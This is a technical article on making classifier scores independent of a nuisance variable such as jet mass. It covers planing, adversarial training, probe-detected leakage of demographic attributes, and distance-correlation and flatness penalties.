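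Suppose that in the two-bin example, 60% of signal jets have two dense regions, whatever their mass, compared with 30% of light background jets and 10% of heavy ones. After planing, a network that can infer the mass gives two-region jets a likelihood ratio of 2 in the light bin and 6 in the heavy bin. A threshold of 3 then accepts 10% of the heavy background and none of the light background.

Removing the mass from the network's inputs would not remove the correlation between its score and the mass. If the network's only input is whether a jet has two dense regions, it gives all two-region jets the same score. A cut that selects these jets accepts 30% of the light background and 10% of the heavy background.

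Dorigo and de Castro Manzano write that planing is less effective when other inputs contain information about the mass. For an ideal classifier, an input that gives only the mass is useless on its own after planing, as in the first Z′ example, but it can still change how the network uses the jet's other features. A network may also fall short of the ideal classifier, especially where a few heavily weighted events carry most of the information.

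Planing also has no adjustable strength. The two mass distributions fix the weights, so each choice of training sample and network gives a single classifier. Users can move the threshold on its score, but they cannot reduce sculpting at the same signal efficiency. Bradshaw and colleagues contrast this with adversarial training, whose strength can be adjusted to produce a family of classifiers. Developers could weaken planing by raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1, but this would only move the classifier back towards ordinary training. Once the distributions match, there is no obvious way to strengthen planing to remove the mass dependence that remains.

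Even so, planing can change which network looks best. Dolan and Ore found that one of the two W taggers in their earlier paper sculpted the background less under ordinary training. With planing, the other sculpted it less at most thresholds, although the first still rejected more background. Neither had a clear advantage for a peak search.

### Simulating the signal at many masses

Planing can only reweight events that are already in the sample. If every signal jet has a mass near 80 GeV, the background weights are close to zero at all other masses, and the network learns almost nothing about classifying jets at 150 GeV. Physicists can fill this gap by simulating particles that resemble the signal but have different masses.

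Aguilar-Saavedra, Joaquim and Seabra drew a new signal mass between 30 and 400 GeV for each simulated event. They then selected jets with masses from 50 to 250 GeV and took equal numbers of signal and background jets from each 50 GeV range. They also gave the network the jet's mass and momentum as inputs, so that it could learn what signal and background look like at each mass. After training, they still had to vary the threshold with mass and momentum to preserve the background's shape.

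The particle transformer in *Particle transformers for identifying Lorentz-boosted Higgs bosons* (CMS Collaboration, 2026) relies on varied masses without such a correction. A transformer is a network that weighs the importance of each input relative to the others. The CMS network sorts jets into 37 classes, including jets from Higgs bosons that decay to two W bosons and then to four quarks.

For the signal, the developers simulated Higgs-like particles with masses from 15 to 250 GeV, in steps of 5 GeV below 50 GeV and 10 GeV above it. Each pair of these particles came from the decay of a heavier particle, whose mass varied from 600 to 6,000 GeV to produce a wide range of jet momenta. The developers also simulated top-like particles with masses from 15 to 250 GeV, so that no mass in this range was unique to the Higgs classes.

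Varying only the Higgs mass would have caused a problem, because the W boson has a fixed mass of about 80 GeV. A particle that decays to two W bosons would then fall into one of three regimes:

- Below about 80 GeV, it is too light to produce even one W boson at its normal mass. Both W bosons are "off-shell", meaning that they exist briefly with a different mass, in this case a lower one.
- Between about 80 and 160 GeV, one W boson can have its normal mass and the other is off-shell. The real Higgs boson, at 125 GeV, is in this range.
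- Above about 160 GeV, both W bosons can have their normal mass.

The energy inside the jet is distributed differently in each regime. The CMS developers found that this variation made the tagger worse at recognising the real Higgs boson and made its performance depend on the jet's mass. They therefore varied the W mass too, keeping it at 0.64 times the Higgs mass, as in the real decay. A simulated Higgs boson of 50 GeV decays to W bosons with a nominal mass of 32 GeV, and one of 250 GeV to W bosons of 160 GeV. One W boson is on-shell and the other off-shell at every Higgs mass, so each decay is roughly a scaled copy of the real one.

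For top-like particles, the developers kept the ratio of the W mass to the top mass at 0.47 on average but let it vary widely between events. They did this to help the tagger recognise new particles that resemble the top quark but have a different mass ratio.

The developers also balanced the sample, because simulating many masses does not by itself give the classes the same mass distribution. They divided jets into 10 GeV bins of mass from 20 to 260 GeV and 11 logarithmically spaced bins of momentum from 200 to 2,500 GeV, and sampled each class evenly across this grid. Each momentum bin is about 26% wider than the one before, so the bins are not concentrated at the highest momenta. The full dataset contained 52.4 million jets.

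The recipe worked well enough for CMS to prefer it to adversarial training, but the developers found some signs of sculpting at the edges of the mass distribution. The tagger is also less useful for particles heavier than those in its training sample. In a search for a new particle that decays to two W bosons, it selected signal jets about a third as efficiently when the new particle's mass was above 250 GeV.

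The CMS paper attributes this drop to the limit of the training range and suggests extending it. A difference in the decays may also have contributed. A particle above 250 GeV normally decays to two on-shell W bosons of 80 GeV, whereas the simulated Higgs-like particles had one W boson off-shell. Extending the range while keeping the mass ratio at 0.64 would not supply examples of decays to two on-shell W bosons.

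### Why the CMS tagger also predicts the mass

The CMS tagger is also trained to estimate each jet's mass, which seems to work against decorrelation. Its training loss is the classification loss plus 0.05 times a penalty for errors in the estimated mass, and the two tasks share almost all of the network.

The two aims are compatible because a score can be computed using the mass and still be independent of it. In the earlier example, two dense regions were three times as common in light background jets as in heavy ones. To accept the same fraction of both, a tagger has to apply a stricter threshold to light jets, so it needs information about their mass. Similarly, a doctor needs a child's age to work out a height percentile, but the percentiles have the same distribution at every age.

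However, predicting the mass does not enforce this independence. Sampling the training classes evenly removes the benefit of using mass by itself as evidence, but the scores must still be tested for any remaining dependence on mass.

### Balancing a training set

Developers in other areas of machine learning also reweight their data, most often because one class is much larger than another. They may give rare examples a larger weight, repeat them, or discard some of the common ones. This balancing does not remove a nuisance variable, because it multiplies the odds between two classes by the same constant for every example, so an ideal classifier ranks the examples as before.

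The CMS developers similarly found that changing the weights of their 37 classes by up to about a factor of ten had little effect on performance, and that they could make the resulting networks equivalent by rescaling their output probabilities. Bradshaw and colleagues multiplied each event's class weight by its planing weight.

To remove a nuisance variable, developers have to balance the classes at each of its values. Suppose hospital A supplies 80 scans of healthy patients and 20 of patients with pneumonia, while hospital B supplies 20 and 80. Weighting the healthy scans by 0.25 in hospital A and 4 in hospital B makes the two diagnoses equally common in each hospital, so the hospital no longer predicts the diagnosis. This is planing with hospitals in place of mass bins, and it requires a record of where each training scan came from.

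The resulting scores can still differ between hospitals, for instance if one has a scanner that makes pneumonia easier to see. If hospital A supplied no healthy scans, reweighting could not balance its data. The classifier's developers would have to collect or create new scans, whereas physicists can simulate a Higgs-like particle at whatever mass is missing.

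## Training against an adversary

Planing makes mass useless as evidence by itself, but it does not penalise a score that still depends on mass. Adversarial training adds this penalty with a second network, the adversary, which predicts the nuisance variable from the classifier's score. If the score makes these predictions more accurate, it carries information about the nuisance variable. Training then adjusts the classifier to make the predictions less accurate.

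### The objective and the algorithm

Louppe and colleagues formulated the version that particle physicists adopted. A classifier f turns an event's inputs x into a score s. The adversary r receives only s and returns a probability distribution r(z | s) over the nuisance z. If the nuisance has a few categories, such as mass bins, the adversary returns one probability for each. If it is continuous, the adversary can model the distribution as a weighted sum of Gaussians and return their means, widths and weights.

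Each network has its own loss:

L_f = average of −log p_f(y | x)

L_r = average of −log r(z | s)

Here p_f(y | x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the event's true class. Training changes the adversary to lower L_r, and it changes the classifier to lower

L_f − λL_r,

where λ is a positive number that sets the weight of independence relative to accuracy. The updates alternate:

1. Hold the classifier fixed. Draw a small batch of events, calculate their scores, and adjust the adversary slightly to lower L_r. Do this K times.
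2. Hold the adversary fixed. Draw another batch and adjust the classifier slightly to lower L_f − λL_r.
3. Return to step 1, and stop after a set number of rounds.

For a peak search, L_r averages over background events only. W jets have masses near 80 GeV, so in a mixed sample any score that separates W jets from background also gives information about mass. An adversary trained on both classes would therefore penalise the classifier for this separation.

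### Why the objective favours independence

For a fixed classifier f, the best possible adversary outputs the true distribution p(z | s) of the nuisance given the score s = f(X). Its loss is then the conditional entropy H(Z | f(X)), which measures how uncertain the nuisance remains once the score is known. This entropy is at most H(Z), the uncertainty without the score, and equals H(Z) only if the score and the nuisance are independent. A classifier that maximizes the best adversary's loss therefore has a score that is independent of the nuisance.

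The difference between the two entropies is the mutual information I(f(X); Z). Against the best adversary, the classifier's objective is therefore

L_f + λI(f(X); Z) − λH(Z).

The last term is constant because the classifier cannot change the masses of the events. In the ideal case, adversarial training therefore minimises the classification loss plus λ times the mutual information between score and mass.

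For example, suppose background jets fall equally often into a light bin and a heavy bin, so that H(Z) is 1 bit. Half of the jets get a high score, and 80% of those are in the heavy bin, compared with 20% of the low-scoring jets. The best adversary gives these probabilities, and its loss is 0.72 bits. The score carries the other 0.28 bits of information about the bin, so the classifier's penalty is 0.28λ.

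Louppe and colleagues used this argument to prove a result about the case λ = 1. The classification loss cannot fall below H(Y | X), the loss of an ideal classifier, so

L_f − H(Z | f(X)) ≥ H(Y | X) − H(Z).

If training reaches this lower bound, the classifier is both optimal and independent of the nuisance. The proof assumes that both networks can represent whatever functions they need and that the adversary is at its optimum for the current classifier. Louppe and colleagues note that they have not proved that the alternating algorithm converges to the solution when K is finite.

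The bound also cannot be reached if no classifier is both optimal and independent. This is usually the case for a W tagger, because the ideal likelihood ratio includes the mass factor. Developers then have to give up some accuracy to gain independence, and λ controls how much. The theory does not determine the best λ, so they have to choose it by how well the final analysis works.

An experiment by Louppe and colleagues shows the effect of the choice of λ. They trained a network to distinguish W jets from ordinary jets in simulated events. The nuisance was whether an event had additional proton collisions; some events had none, and others had an average of 50. They calculated the expected significance of 100 signal events on a background of 1,000, allowing for uncertainty about the nuisance. Without an adversary, the best threshold gave a significance of about 7. With λ = 10 it gave about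 7.8, although the classifier was less accurate. With λ = 500 the significance fell again because the classifier lost too much accuracy.

### Gradient reversal

Gradient reversal trains both networks in a single pass. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced it, and *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) describes it at greater length.

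Neural networks usually learn by backpropagation, in which a forward pass calculates the output and the loss, and a backward pass calculates the gradient, which is how much the loss changes for a small change in each weight. A gradient reversal layer sits between the classifier and the adversary. It leaves its input unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ in the backward pass.

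The adversary's weights come after this layer, so the ordinary gradient updates them to lower L_r. The layer reverses the gradient before it reaches the classifier's weights, which therefore change to raise L_r. Suppose that increasing one of the classifier's weights raises L_f at a rate of 0.5 and L_r at a rate of 0.2. With λ = 10, the combined gradient is 0.5 − 10 × 0.2 = −1.5, so the training step increases the weight, even though this makes the classification worse.

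The two papers place λ differently. In the 2015 paper, the layer multiplies the gradient by −1 and λ multiplies the adversary's whole loss, so λ also scales the adversary's own updates. With λ = 0.1, the adversary would take steps a tenth as large as in the 2014 version.

The proof assumes that the adversary has reached its optimum, but gradient reversal normally updates the adversary only once for each classifier update. One small step may leave it far from that optimum. Developers can compensate by giving the adversary a higher learning rate, which makes each step larger.

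### The score or an internal layer

Ganin and colleagues worked on a different problem, domain adaptation. They wanted a classifier trained on labelled examples from one source, such as synthetic images, to work on unlabelled examples from another, such as photographs. Their adversary predicted which source an example came from using the network's internal representation, the list of numbers it calculates before the final classification. The adversary of Louppe and colleagues receives only the final score.

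Making the representation independent of the nuisance is a stronger requirement than making only the score independent of it. If the representation contains no information about mass, no score calculated from it can depend on mass, but a network can use mass internally to produce a score that is independent of it. An adversary that receives the score allows this internal use, while one that receives an internal layer penalises it.

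Louppe and colleagues note that their proof requires only the classifier's score to be independent of the nuisance variable. That is also enough for a peak search, because physicists cut only on the score. Requiring the representation to be independent too makes sense if other people will train new classifiers on it, or if it must not reveal private information.

Independence from mass is also harder to enforce in a hidden layer than in the classifier's output. A small adversary can learn how mass varies with a single number, but it may miss a complicated pattern across hundreds of numbers. The theory behind Ganin and colleagues' method requires the adversary to be at least as flexible as the part of the network that predicts the label. *Multi-layer Domain Adaptation for Deep Convolutional Networks* (2019) extends this approach by placing a separate adversary after each of several layers.

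### An adversarial jet tagger

*Decorrelated Jet Substructure Tagging using Adversarial Neural Networks* (Shimmin, Sadowski and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to jet mass. The simulated signal was a 100 GeV Z′ boson that decayed to two quarks and recoiled against a photon. The background was ordinary jets produced with a photon.

The classifier had eleven inputs. Four described the jet's direction, transverse momentum and mass, three described its internal structure, and four described the photon. The classifier had three hidden layers of 300 nodes each, while the adversary had one hidden layer of 50 nodes.

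Shimmin and colleagues divided the mass range into ten bins that each held a tenth of the background, and the adversary predicted a probability for each bin rather than a continuous value for the mass. If the score contained no information about the mass, the best the adversary could do was to give every bin a probability of 10%.

They set λ to 100 and gave signal events zero weight in the adversary's loss. To keep the adversary close to its optimum, they first trained it for 100 updates with the classifier fixed, and they set its learning rate to 1.0, a thousand times the classifier's.

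They then estimated the significance of 100 signal events on a background of 1,000. For each threshold, they fitted simulated signal and background shapes to the mass histogram of the accepted events, assuming an uncertainty of either 5% or 50% in the total background. The table gives the results at each tagger's best threshold. The variable τ₂₁ is a standard measure of whether a jet has two dense regions.

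| Background uncertainty | Tagger | Signal kept | Background kept | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Adversarial network | 44% | 6% | 5.05 |
| 5% | Ordinary network | 39% | 3% | 4.97 |
| 5% | τ₂₁ alone | 44% | 19% | 4.00 |
| 50% | Adversarial network | 82% | 48% | 3.67 |
| 50% | Ordinary network | 100% | 100% | 2.82 |
| 50% | τ₂₁ alone | 60% | 32% | 3.00 |

With an uncertainty of 5%, the adversary made almost no difference. The ordinary network sculpted the background to look like the signal, but this did little harm because the background's shape and approximate size were already specified in the fit.

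With a 50% uncertainty, the fit needed the sidebands to determine the amount of background, but the ordinary network's cuts removed them. That network's best threshold kept every event, so its significance of 2.82 is the same as without a tagger. The adversarial network raised this to 3.67 with a loose cut. Shimmin and colleagues think their test probably understates the harm from sculpting, because the fit assumed the simulated background shape was correct.

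CMS later used the same principle in a tagger called DeepAK8-MD, which Schwarz (2020) describes in *New jet tagging techniques at CMS*.

### What the jet adversary left behind

The adversarial network worked best with a loose cut, partly because tighter cuts still distorted the mass distribution of the accepted background. At 50% signal efficiency, the distortion was significant and larger than that from a cut on τ₂₁.

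The network's average score was nearly flat in mass, so a plot of the average did not reveal that the distribution of scores around it still varied with mass. Suppose all background jets at 60 GeV score 0.3, while 90% of those at 100 GeV score 0.25 and 10% score 0.75. The average is 0.3 at both masses, but a cut at 0.7 accepts only jets at 100 GeV.

Shimmin and colleagues also trained an adversary to predict log(m/p_T), where m is the jet's mass and p_T its momentum transverse to the beam. The average score became flat in this variable, but the distortion of the mass distribution was much worse than before. Even independence from the ratio would not guarantee independence from the mass. Suppose background jets have a ratio m/p_T of 0.2 or 0.4 and a p_T of 200 or 400 GeV, with all four combinations equally common. Their masses are then 40, 80, 80 and 160 GeV. A cut that accepts only jets with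 a p_T of 400 GeV leaves the ratios evenly split but removes every jet at 40 GeV and half of those at 80 GeV.

A similar problem arose when they trained one network for several possible Z′ masses. The network received the assumed Z′ mass as an extra input, so that physicists could use the same tagger to search for particles of different masses. If the adversary did not also receive this input, the average score was independent of jet mass when all the assumed Z′ masses were combined, but not at each one. Physicists need independence at each mass because they would assume one Z′ mass at a time in a search. Giving the assumed mass to the adversary largely solved the problem.

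These results agree with the general assessment in Duarte, Seljak and Terao's review for particle physicists, *Machine Learning* (2025), that such training reduces a model's sensitivity to a nuisance but typically does not eliminate it.

### Why the training is hard

The goal of adversarial training is a saddle point, where the objective is at a minimum with respect to the classifier's weights and at a maximum with respect to the adversary's, whereas ordinary training minimises a single loss. Kasieczka and Shih warn that without careful tuning the training easily becomes unstable and diverges to a meaningless result, because the classifier's objective has no lower limit.

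The example with two mass bins shows how this can happen. The adversary has learned that 80% of high-scoring jets are heavy and 80% of low-scoring jets are light. If the classifier makes its score independent of mass, the adversary's loss rises from 0.72 to 1.32 bits. If the classifier instead reverses the pattern, so that 80% of high-scoring jets are light and 80% of low-scoring jets are heavy, the loss rises to 1.92 bits. Training therefore rewards the reversal more than independence. Once the adversary adapts, its loss returns to 0.72 bits, because the score depends on mass as much as it did before the reversal.

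An adversary that gives the true mass bin a probability of 1% has a loss of 6.6 bits, and the loss grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. If the adversary were always at its optimum, the classifier could never gain more than H(Z), so the problem comes from the adversary's delay in adapting.

A delayed or inflexible adversary can also make the penalty too small. If its predictions differ from the true distribution p(z | s), its loss is higher than the best adversary's, and training treats the excess as evidence that s is independent of z. In the same example, an adversary that always gives each bin a probability of 50% has a loss of 1 bit, the same as if the score were independent of mass. The classifier is then not penalized for the 0.28 bits of information that its score gives about mass.

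Binning the mass also weakens the adversary. An adversary that predicts only which of ten equally populated background mass bins a jet falls in cannot penalise a peak that changes the mass distribution only within one bin. These bins are widest where the background is sparsest.

Like other measures that average over all scores, the adversary's loss barely changes when a strong dependence on mass is confined to the few highest-scoring events. Shimmin and colleagues trained on batches with 100 background events, so each batch had on average only one from the top 1%.

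To make the training stable, Kasieczka and Shih trained the classifier alone for 200 passes through the data, then the adversary alone for 20, and then both together for another 200. In the last phase, the adversary's initial learning rate was about 33 times the classifier's. For a classifier that used jet images, they needed a different schedule and a ratio of 1,000.

Their adversary modelled the mass distribution with 20 Gaussian curves. It also received the jet's transverse momentum, so it could detect dependence on mass among jets of similar momentum. They tuned the settings by hand, and adding the adversary more than doubled the number of settings. The extra work can be worthwhile, since Kasieczka and Shih describe adversarial training as the most promising method in an earlier ATLAS comparison.

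### Leakage past the adversary

If the adversary predicts the nuisance no better than chance, the score or representation may be independent of the nuisance, or the adversary may have failed to learn the dependence. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* that an adversary can perform at chance even when the dependence remains.

Elazar and Goldberg trained networks on tweets for two tasks: predicting whether a tweet had contained positive or negative emojis, and predicting whether it had mentioned another user. They used an adversary with gradient reversal to remove information about the author's race, gender or age from the internal representation. The race labels were estimates based on language and location. They balanced the data so that a random guess about any attribute would be right 50% of the time.

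After the network was trained and frozen, a new classifier, called a probe, learned to predict the attribute from the network's representation. In the first row of the table, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, but a probe with the same architecture reached 56.0% on the same data.

| Task | Attribute | Probe accuracy, no adversary | Probe accuracy, with adversary | Task accuracy, no adversary | Task accuracy, with adversary |
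|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emojis | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% | 64.7% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% | 81.5% |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% | 72.5% |

Training against the adversary removed more than half of the recoverable information about race in the emoji task, measured as accuracy above chance, but little of the information about gender or age. The adversary's own accuracy was around 50% in every case, so it could not be used to detect how much information remained.

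The network had not removed the attributes even from its training tweets, so overfitting does not seem to be the explanation. When Elazar and Goldberg trained probes on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the other 10%, the probes did better than chance, with accuracies of 58.1% to 64.3%. A more likely explanation is that the adversary had to learn from a representation that kept changing, while the probe could learn from a fixed one. Rare words also seem to have contributed, because the network had few opportunities to adjust its treatment of them and some strongly indicated one group.

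### How much the leakage matters

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) questioned what the probes had detected. They repeated the experiments on gender and age, then tested the probes on text from other collections, including blogs, hotel reviews and other tweets.

A probe tested on tweets from the original collection, by people who were not in the training data, predicted age with 53.5% accuracy after adversarial training and 67.9% without it. On other collections, most results were close to 50%, even for the network trained without an adversary, with exceptions such as 55.1% for age in blogs after adversarial training. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the probes had mostly learned correlations specific to one sample, which would not bias the network's decisions on new text. They recommended testing probes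 on new samples and in new domains.

This is a good reason not to treat every successful probe as evidence of unfair decisions. But Barrett and colleagues did not retest race, for which the probes had reached the highest accuracy. The adversary's accuracy is also still an unreliable test, because the adversary was at chance on data from which a new probe could recover the attribute. If the aim is privacy, a correlation specific to one sample can still expose the people in it.

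### Stronger adversaries and new probes

Elazar and Goldberg tried to strengthen the adversary by enlarging its hidden layer from 300 nodes to as many as 8,000, varying λ from 0.5 to 5, and using several adversaries at once. Each change helped in some cases, but none removed all the leakage, and no single setting was consistently best.

In the emoji task, five adversaries lowered the probe's accuracy at predicting race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but two adversaries raised it to 57.4%. The network could not learn the main task at all with ten adversaries, or with one adversary at λ = 5. In a version of the data where race was correlated with the emojis, larger adversaries made the leakage worse, raising the probe's accuracy from 60.6% with the standard adversary to as much as 69.4%.

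Newer methods have the same weakness. *PASS* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six adversarial methods that alter motion-sensor data to hide a person's gender and identity while preserving information about their activity. On a measure that rises with a classifier's accuracy, the adversaries used in training scored between 0% and 18.2% for gender, but classifiers trained afterwards on the altered data scored between 56.0% and 65.7%. For one method, the score rose from 0.0% to 64.2%. Chen and colleagues therefore abandoned adversarial training and instead replaced each person's data with a randomly chosen example from a fixed set.

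Even a new probe can be too weak to detect all the leakage. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) tested networks that compress face images for transmission, first with a standard probe and then with a larger one trained for ten times as long. With the standard probe, leakage was 0.552 for an adversarial method and 0.564 for a network with no protection. With the stronger probe, it was 0.571 and 0.572, so the adversarial method's advantage almost vanished. Leakage from the paper's own method fell from 0.552 to 0.535, though part of that fall may have come from the probe overfitting. Each method was run only three times.

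A linear probe can also be enough to reveal leakage. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) found that logistic regression could recover considerable information after adversarial training. The probe was less accurate than without the adversary, so the training had removed some of the information.

If a probe predicts the nuisance Z with average loss L on new data, the representation contains at least H(Z) − L of information about Z, apart from statistical error. A probe can therefore detect leakage but not rule it out, because a better probe might find information that the first one missed.

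Other researchers have looked for methods that do not depend on a trained adversary. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, gradually remove an attribute from a finished representation and track how much useful information is lost with it. They report a better trade-off than earlier methods. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) derives guarantees against nonlinear probes for a representation independent of the attribute, but developers still have to achieve that independence in training. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) described the general problem as "largely an open problem".

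Physicists who need only an independent score have an easier task, because they can check the accepted background for sculpting without a probe. Adversarial training is still hard to get working, which led Kasieczka and Shih to look for a penalty that needs no second network.

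## Penalising dependence directly in the loss

An adversary is a roundabout way to measure how strongly a score depends on mass. If developers can calculate the dependence directly from a batch of events, they can add it to the loss and train a single network:

L = L_class + λ × (dependence between score and mass).

The measure has to be zero only when the classifier's scores and the nuisance variable are independent. It also has to vary smoothly with the scores, because backpropagation needs a gradient. Linear correlation fails the first requirement. Mutual information meets it, but estimating it takes either binning or an auxiliary classifier. Kasieczka and Shih note that using an auxiliary classifier leads back to adversarial training.

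### Distance correlation

Kasieczka and Shih chose distance correlation instead. Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov (2008), in *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances*, define it using the distances between pairs of sample values. For mass m and score s, the squared distance covariance is

dCov²(m, s) = ⟨|m − m′| |s − s′|⟩ + ⟨|m − m′|⟩⟨|s − s′|⟩ − 2⟨|m − m′| |s − s″|⟩.

The angle brackets denote averages over events, and the primes mark a second and a third event. In the last term, the mass distance is between the first and second events, and the score distance is between the first and third. If mass and score are independent, all three averages equal ⟨|m − m′|⟩⟨|s − s′|⟩, and the terms cancel.

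The converse also holds, though it is not obvious from this formula. The same quantity equals a weighted integral of the squared difference between two functions, one describing the joint distribution of mass and score and the other describing the joint distribution they would have if they were independent. Because a squared difference cannot be negative, the integral is zero only if the two functions agree, which means that mass and score are independent.

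Dividing by the corresponding quantities for each variable alone gives a number between 0 and 1:

dCorr²(m, s) = dCov²(m, s) / √[dCov²(m, m) × dCov²(s, s)].

Without this step, a classifier could lower the penalty simply by squeezing all its scores closer together. For W tagging, Kasieczka and Shih calculate the penalty on background events only, so the full loss is

L = L_class + λ dCorr²(m, s) for background.

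Suppose three equally likely background events have masses of −1, 0 and 1 on some rescaled axis, and the score is m², so the scores are 1, 0 and 1. The linear correlation is zero, because the score rises equally on both sides. There are nine ordered pairs of events, counting each event paired with itself. Over these pairs, the mean mass distance is 8/9, the mean score distance is 4/9, and the mean product of the two is also 4/9. The average in the last term is 10/27. The squared distance covariance is therefore

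4/9 + (8/9 × 4/9) − 2 × 10/27 = 8/81.

The same calculation gives 40/81 for mass with itself and 16/81 for the score with itself, so dCorr² is 8/√640, or about 0.32. The penalty is therefore positive even though the linear correlation is zero.

### Why the batches have to be large

The classification loss is an average over events, so even a small batch gives an unbiased estimate of it. Distance correlation, however, compares events with one another, and its simple sample formula gives a positive value even when mass and score are independent. If both are also uniformly distributed, dCorr² averages about 2.5/n for n independent events.

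Kasieczka and Shih used batches of 2,048 events, which they found helped numerical stability. Their training sample had 250,000 signal jets and 110,000 background jets, so a typical batch would contain about 630 background jets and give a chance value of about 0.004. A batch of 100 events would contain about 30 background jets, giving a chance value of about 0.08. They found no practical benefit from an unbiased version of the formula at their batch size.

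Even a batch of 2,048 is small for detecting a peak that appears only after a tight cut. In the earlier example, the cut keeps 1% of the background and favours 80 GeV. If passing scores 1 and failing scores 0, the squared distance correlation between score and mass is only 0.0024, although the cut creates a false peak of more than twenty standard deviations. A batch with 630 background jets would give about the same value by chance if the cut were independent of mass. Training can still respond to such a dependence, because the noise averages out over many batches, but λ has to be large. Kasieczka and Shih tried values up to 600, at which a dCorr² of 0.0024 adds 1.4 to the loss, compared with a classification loss of 0.69 for a classifier that always outputs 0.5.

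### One setting instead of a second network

The penalty has no trainable weights. Developers choose its strength, λ, and varying it gives a range of taggers from the most accurate to the most decorrelated. On simulated W jets, Kasieczka and Shih got results comparable to those of adversarial training with far less tuning.

Their claim that the method needs no additional tuning does not always hold. CMS physicists later used distance correlation to make two scores independent of each other and found that the best λ depended strongly on the learning rate and batch size. They had to scan all three, with batches of 10,000 to 20,000 events and λ between 5,000 and 50,000.

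### Is the objective convex?

Kasieczka and Shih say the training is stable because the penalty preserves the "convex objective" of the original loss, and Kitouni and colleagues also call the loss convex. A convex function's value midway between two points is never higher than the average of its values at those points, so any local minimum is a global one.

A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, with or without the penalty. Swapping two hidden nodes, along with their connections, leaves the network's output and loss unchanged. Averaging the weights of the original and swapped networks makes the two nodes identical, which usually raises the loss above that of either network.

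The usual classification loss is a convex function of the scores, but the penalty is not. For example, if four background jets have masses of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the squared distance correlation between mass and score is 0.28 for scores of 1, 0, 1 and 1, and 0.65 for scores of 0, 1, 1 and 1. Averaging the two sets of scores gives ½, ½, 1 and 1, for which the squared distance correlation is 0.83. If it were convex, it could be no higher there than the average of the first two values, 0.46.

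Training is more stable because every update is meant to lower the same function, which cannot fall below zero. The penalty also depends only on the current scores, so it responds immediately when they change. In the earlier example with two mass bins, the classifier could temporarily fool the adversary by reversing which bin got the high scores. Here the reversal gains nothing, because the squared distance correlation is 0.36 for both patterns.

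### Flatness penalties

Another option is to compare the distribution of scores in each mass bin with the overall distribution. Rogozhnikov and colleagues did this for boosted decision trees, about five years before Kasieczka and Shih's paper, with a penalty they call the flatness loss:

L_flat = Σ_b w_b ∫ [F_b(s) − F(s)]² ds.

F_b and F are again the cumulative score distributions in mass bin b and overall. This integral differs from the Cramér–von Mises measure only in weighting all scores equally, instead of giving more weight to common scores.

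Suppose 60% of the background in a jet's mass bin scores below that jet, compared with 50% of all background. Scores near the jet's are too low in that bin, so the penalty's gradient pushes the jet's score up. Rogozhnikov and colleagues rejected a similar penalty based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Its gradient is zero for every event that scores above the point where the largest gap occurs, which makes training unstable.

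On the charmed-particle decays described earlier, a classifier trained with the flatness loss accepted similar fractions of background under the signal peak and in the training region. However, the penalty does not guarantee independence outside the mass range used in training.

Andrews and colleagues used a Cramér–von Mises penalty to suppress their image network's dependence on the Higgs mass. They compared each event with its 12 nearest neighbours in mass instead of using fixed bins. They set λ to 0.15 for the central part of the detector and 0.2 for the wider region, to bring the Cramér–von Mises measure below 0.002 and 0.004 respectively.

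These penalties, like the measures they are based on, barely respond to a false peak that appears only after a tight cut. Kitouni and colleagues point out that analysts who know how they will use the score can give the relevant thresholds more weight in the integral.

### Allowing a harmless dependence

A peak search can tolerate a score that depends on mass, provided that the cut creates no localised structure. Kitouni and colleagues built this freedom into the loss with a method they call moment decomposition. They rescale the mass to run from −1 to 1, then approximate the mass dependence of F_m(s), the cumulative score distribution in mass bin m, by a sum of Legendre polynomials:

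F_m^ℓ(s) = c₀(s)P₀(m) + … + c_ℓ(s)P_ℓ(m).

The first three polynomials are P₀ = 1, P₁ = m and P₂ = (3m² − 1)/2. The coefficients, called Legendre moments, are

c_l(s) = [(2l + 1)/2] ∫ P_l(m) F_m(s) dm,

where the integral runs from −1 to 1 and becomes a sum over mass bins in practice. The loss penalises only what the polynomials cannot describe:

L = L_class + λ Σ_m ∫ [F_m(s) − F_m^ℓ(s)]² ds.

With ℓ = 0, the score distribution must be the same in every bin. Moment decomposition is then equivalent to the flatness loss if the bins have equal widths and equal numbers of events. Otherwise the two can differ greatly, because moment decomposition does not give sparse bins less weight. With ℓ = 1, the fraction of background that passes a cut can change linearly with mass, and with ℓ = 2 it can change quadratically.

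In the earlier five-bin example, a cut that accepts 0.6%, 0.8%, 1.0%, 1.2% and 1.4% of the background incurs almost no penalty with ℓ = 1. The cut that favours 80 GeV still incurs the full penalty, because its acceptance pattern is symmetric and so has no linear part. With ℓ = 2, a parabola fits that pattern well enough to remove more than half of the penalty. The quadratic version can therefore leave a broad hump in the middle of the mass range, which is safe only if the analyst's background fit can reproduce it.

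Kitouni and colleagues let analysts set a maximum for the linear slope or require the quadratic dependence to be monotonic. The slope of F_m^ℓ with ℓ = 2 is c₁ + 3c₂m, which cannot change sign for m between −1 and 1 if 3|c₂| is no larger than |c₁|. The software replaces c₂ with a function that always satisfies this limit.

### What forced independence can waste

The toy simulation with two types of background, described earlier, shows the benefit. x₁, the input that does not reveal the mass, follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 for signal, 0 for the first type of background (most common at low masses) and −4 for the second (most common at high masses).

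A cut at x₁ = 1 keeps half of the signal, 15.9% of the first background type and almost none of the second. The fraction of background that passes therefore falls linearly with mass, from 15.9% at the lowest mass to nearly zero at the highest, so the cut creates no false peak.

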